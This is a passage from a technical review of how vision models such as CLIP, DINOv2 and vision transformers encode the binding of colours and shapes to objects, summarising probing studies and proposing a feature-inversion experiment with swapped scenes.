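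A large change may mean only that the vectors gained information about the second object, while the plane remained decodable. Training a readout for planes on those positions alone, over many scenes, would show whether information about the plane was lost.

Stone and colleagues trained networks to keep an object's features the same with and without its surroundings. They tested the method on photographs from MS-COCO, where objects come with outlines, using objects from 20 categories that each covered at least 7,000 pixels. Vicarious reports a significant improvement in recognition, consistent across the 20 categories. One comparison network had trained partly on cut-out objects against a black background, so access to the outlines alone doesn't explain the gain.

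The gain was similar for objects in their usual surroundings and for objects pasted into unrelated photographs. If the gain came mainly from ignoring the surroundings, it should have been larger for the pasted objects. The extra training term may also have helped in another way, perhaps by making it clearer which pixels each label referred to.

Independence from neighbours is different from binding, which means recording which properties belong together. These networks had a separate readout weight for every position, so they didn't have to preserve the pairing of properties through pooling. If they had pooled their features across positions, preserving the pairing would have required conjunction features, which respond to specific combinations of properties.

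### Captions that CLIP confuses

Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, tested binding in CLIP with rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. CLIP had to choose among five descriptions for each picture. When the picture contained one object, CLIP chose correctly 92% of the time on the main test set. When it contained two, such as a red cube and a yellow sphere, the wrong options included "red sphere" and "yellow cube", and accuracy fell to 31%.

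Guessing among the five options would give 20% accuracy. A model that recognises the colours and shapes but not their pairing can usually rule out two options and guess among the other three, which gives 33%. CLIP's 31% is close to that. But on a smaller set of combinations it scored only 7%, so it also seems to favour some descriptions regardless of the picture. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the training combinations to 87%, but its accuracy on the main test set fell to 0.25%.

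The fault could lie in the image vectors, the text vectors or the comparison between them. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, separated these possibilities. They confirmed that CLIP picked the correct caption over its swapped version only 50% to 56% of the time, at or near chance. For each kind of object, they then trained a linear readout to predict the object's colour or other attribute from the image vector. In scenes with two objects, these readouts were right 95% to 99% of the time.

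A model that knew only the two colours present would be right about half the time. As a control, the researchers trained image encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, and readouts on these encoders reached only 66%. CLIP's image vectors therefore record the pairing in simple scenes. A single linear map applied to the text vectors raised caption accuracy on one dataset from 58% to 95%, so much of the failure comes from how CLIP compares image and text vectors.

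Another of their experiments is less convincing than it looks, because counting is enough to solve the task. A linear readout had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, and it was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. But the number of red objects equals the number of cubes unless the red sphere is present, which adds one more red object. Features that only add up colours and shapes would contain that difference without recording which colour belongs to which shape.

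### Where CLIP keeps the pairing

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, examined how a single CLIP vector can record which parts belong together. They estimated a vector for each object, such as "red cube", by averaging over all scenes that contained it. On a set of rendered animals, the sum of two object vectors explained 75% of the variance in CLIP's image vectors for two-object scenes, or 84% when the object vectors could depend on position. For an untrained network, the figures were 47% and 53%.

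They then subtracted the vectors for the individual concepts from each scene and trained new readouts on the remainder. Accuracy for concepts fell from 94% to 5%, but accuracy for whole objects fell only from 96% to 85%. The part of the object vectors that the concepts don't explain is therefore enough to identify most objects. This fits the calculation with the coloured shapes, where only the interaction can preserve the pairing in a sum.

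To test whether a general rule produces these interactions, Uselis and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from a list of the colours and shapes in the scene. They then tested the networks on scenes made up entirely of combinations left out of training. The predicted vectors usually contained the right concepts, but for image encoders they never identified more than 20% of the objects. CLIP seems to store something closer to a lookup table of specific combinations than a rule for combining parts, although a different method might still find a rule.

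Such a rule is possible in principle. The researchers also trained transformers from scratch on scenes described in symbols. Once training covered enough combinations, the transformers recognised new objects almost perfectly. A formula that adds products of concept vectors to the usual sum predicted these transformers' features well. When they fitted the same formula to CLIP and DINOv2, the researchers could recover the concepts but almost none of the objects.

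### How much pairing fits into one vector

Two objects are an easy case. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured binding in crowded scenes, using bits of information. If two swapped scenes are equally likely, knowing the colours and shapes leaves one bit of uncertainty, and features that record the pairing remove it. In general, the binding information in features Z is

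I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z),

where O lists which objects are present, H(O) is the uncertainty about that list before seeing the features, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so a better probe might find more information.

Each test picture contained 18 objects drawn from 64 possible combinations of colour and shape. The researchers trained several kinds of probe on the encoder DINOv2. The last column of the table shows how much of the pairing the probes recovered beyond what the colours and shapes alone imply.

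| Features | Probe | Uncertainty removed | Pairing recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | Linear | 14% | 1% |
| Class token | Quadratic | 45% | 38% |
| Class token | Deep network | 49% | 42% |
| All patch tokens | Attention | 92% | 94% |

In these scenes, a linear readout of the class token recovers almost none of the pairing. A quadratic probe, which also uses products of features, recovers much more. The patch tokens hold nearly all of it, but they also contain far more numbers than the class token, which may explain part of the gap. The class token isn't a plain average of the patch tokens. On a similar set with seven colours and seven shapes, probes given the class token combined with the average of the patch tokens recovered 42% of the pairing for DINOv2 and 48% for CLIP.

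### Do patches carry a tag for their object?

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for something like tags in the patch vectors. They trained probes to decide whether two patches of a photograph lie on the same object. The most successful probe projects the two patch vectors, x and y, onto a small number of directions and compares the results:

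p = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b),

where σ turns the score into a probability. A linear probe did worse, as one would expect of tags. If the tags are +1 and −1, their product shows directly whether they match, but no threshold on their sum does, because matching tags can add up to +2 or −2 and different tags add up to 0.

Always answering "different" would be right for 72.6% of pairs.

| Network | Best accuracy | Depth of best layer |
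|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 78% |
| Vision transformer, supervised on ImageNet | 84.2% | 39% |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 65% |
| MAE | 76.3% | 13% |

MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches, has almost no signal of which parts belong together, so the transformer design alone doesn't produce it. The supervised network is the most relevant here because it is a classifier. Its signal is strongest less than halfway through its layers, while inversion experiments usually start from the last layers. In a test picture with several red cars, DINOv2's middle layers separated the cars, but its later layers increasingly grouped them.

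The signal also seems to matter for other tasks. When Li and colleagues shuffled the part of DINOv2's patch vectors that the probe used and retrained a readout to outline individual objects, its overlap score fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. When they instead replaced that part with its average over each true object, the score rose to 37.0%.

*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found that the signal that two patches belong to the same object weakens with distance. For large objects in DINOv3, the probe gave patches of the same object an average probability of 0.74 of belonging together when they were less than three patches apart, but only about 0.50 when more than 22 apart. It also confused two objects of the same class 12 to 13 percentage points more often than two objects of different classes.

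Singal attributes the decline to the features because three kinds of probe all showed it. But all three learned from similar training pairs, in which patches of the same object are usually close together. If the features contain any information about position, a good probe should learn to treat distance as evidence against a match. Training on pairs with equal distances for matches and non-matches would make distance useless for identifying matches. The confusion within classes is harder to explain this way, because it remained when Singal compared pairs at equal distances.

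### Inverting two swapped scenes

Probes show that the features contain information about which parts belong together, but not whether an inverted image would preserve it. One could test this by inverting the features of rendered images that show either a red mug beside a blue bowl or a blue mug beside a red bowl, with each object on the left in half the pictures. Mugs and bowls would suit a generator trained on photographs better than abstract shapes would.

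One would invert both a classifier's final feature map and its pooled vector for each scene, many times with different random seeds. Only images that match the target features well and show one mug and one bowl, one red and one blue, would count. The score would be the share of these images in which each object keeps its original colour. One can read the colours from the pixels inside each object's outline, so no second network is needed to match colours to objects.

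If the features don't record the pairing, the score should average 50% over the two scenes. A generator that prefers red mugs would raise the score for one scene and lower it for the other. With 200 usable images, the score would rarely fall outside 43% to 57% by chance.

Success with the feature map would be unsurprising, because the mug's colour and shape affect the same positions and FeatInv tends to keep content where it was. Even a network with random weights might pass, so the test should include one for comparison. Overlapping objects would make the test harder, because more of the feature vectors would depend on both objects.

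The pooled vector is the more informative case. A score clearly above 50% would mean the pairing is preserved after averaging, either through conjunctions of colour and shape or through channels that link properties to locations. A score near 50% could mean the pairing is lost or the inversion is too inaccurate to recover it. FeatInv handles pooled vectors poorly, so the slower guided search of Shirahama and colleagues would be a better choice. One should also measure the distance between the two scenes' pooled vectors. If it is smaller than the search's usual error, we could conclude little about the classifier from a score of 50%.

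These binding studies examined the features with probes, captions and similarity searches, and none ran this test. Uselis and colleagues came closest. They took CLIP's vector for a scene, subtracted the vector for one object and added the vector for the same object with one property changed, such as its colour. On rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders, readouts from the edited vectors matched the intended scene 98% of the time, and a similarity search always found that scene. Inverting the edited vectors would show whether the new colour appears on the right object.
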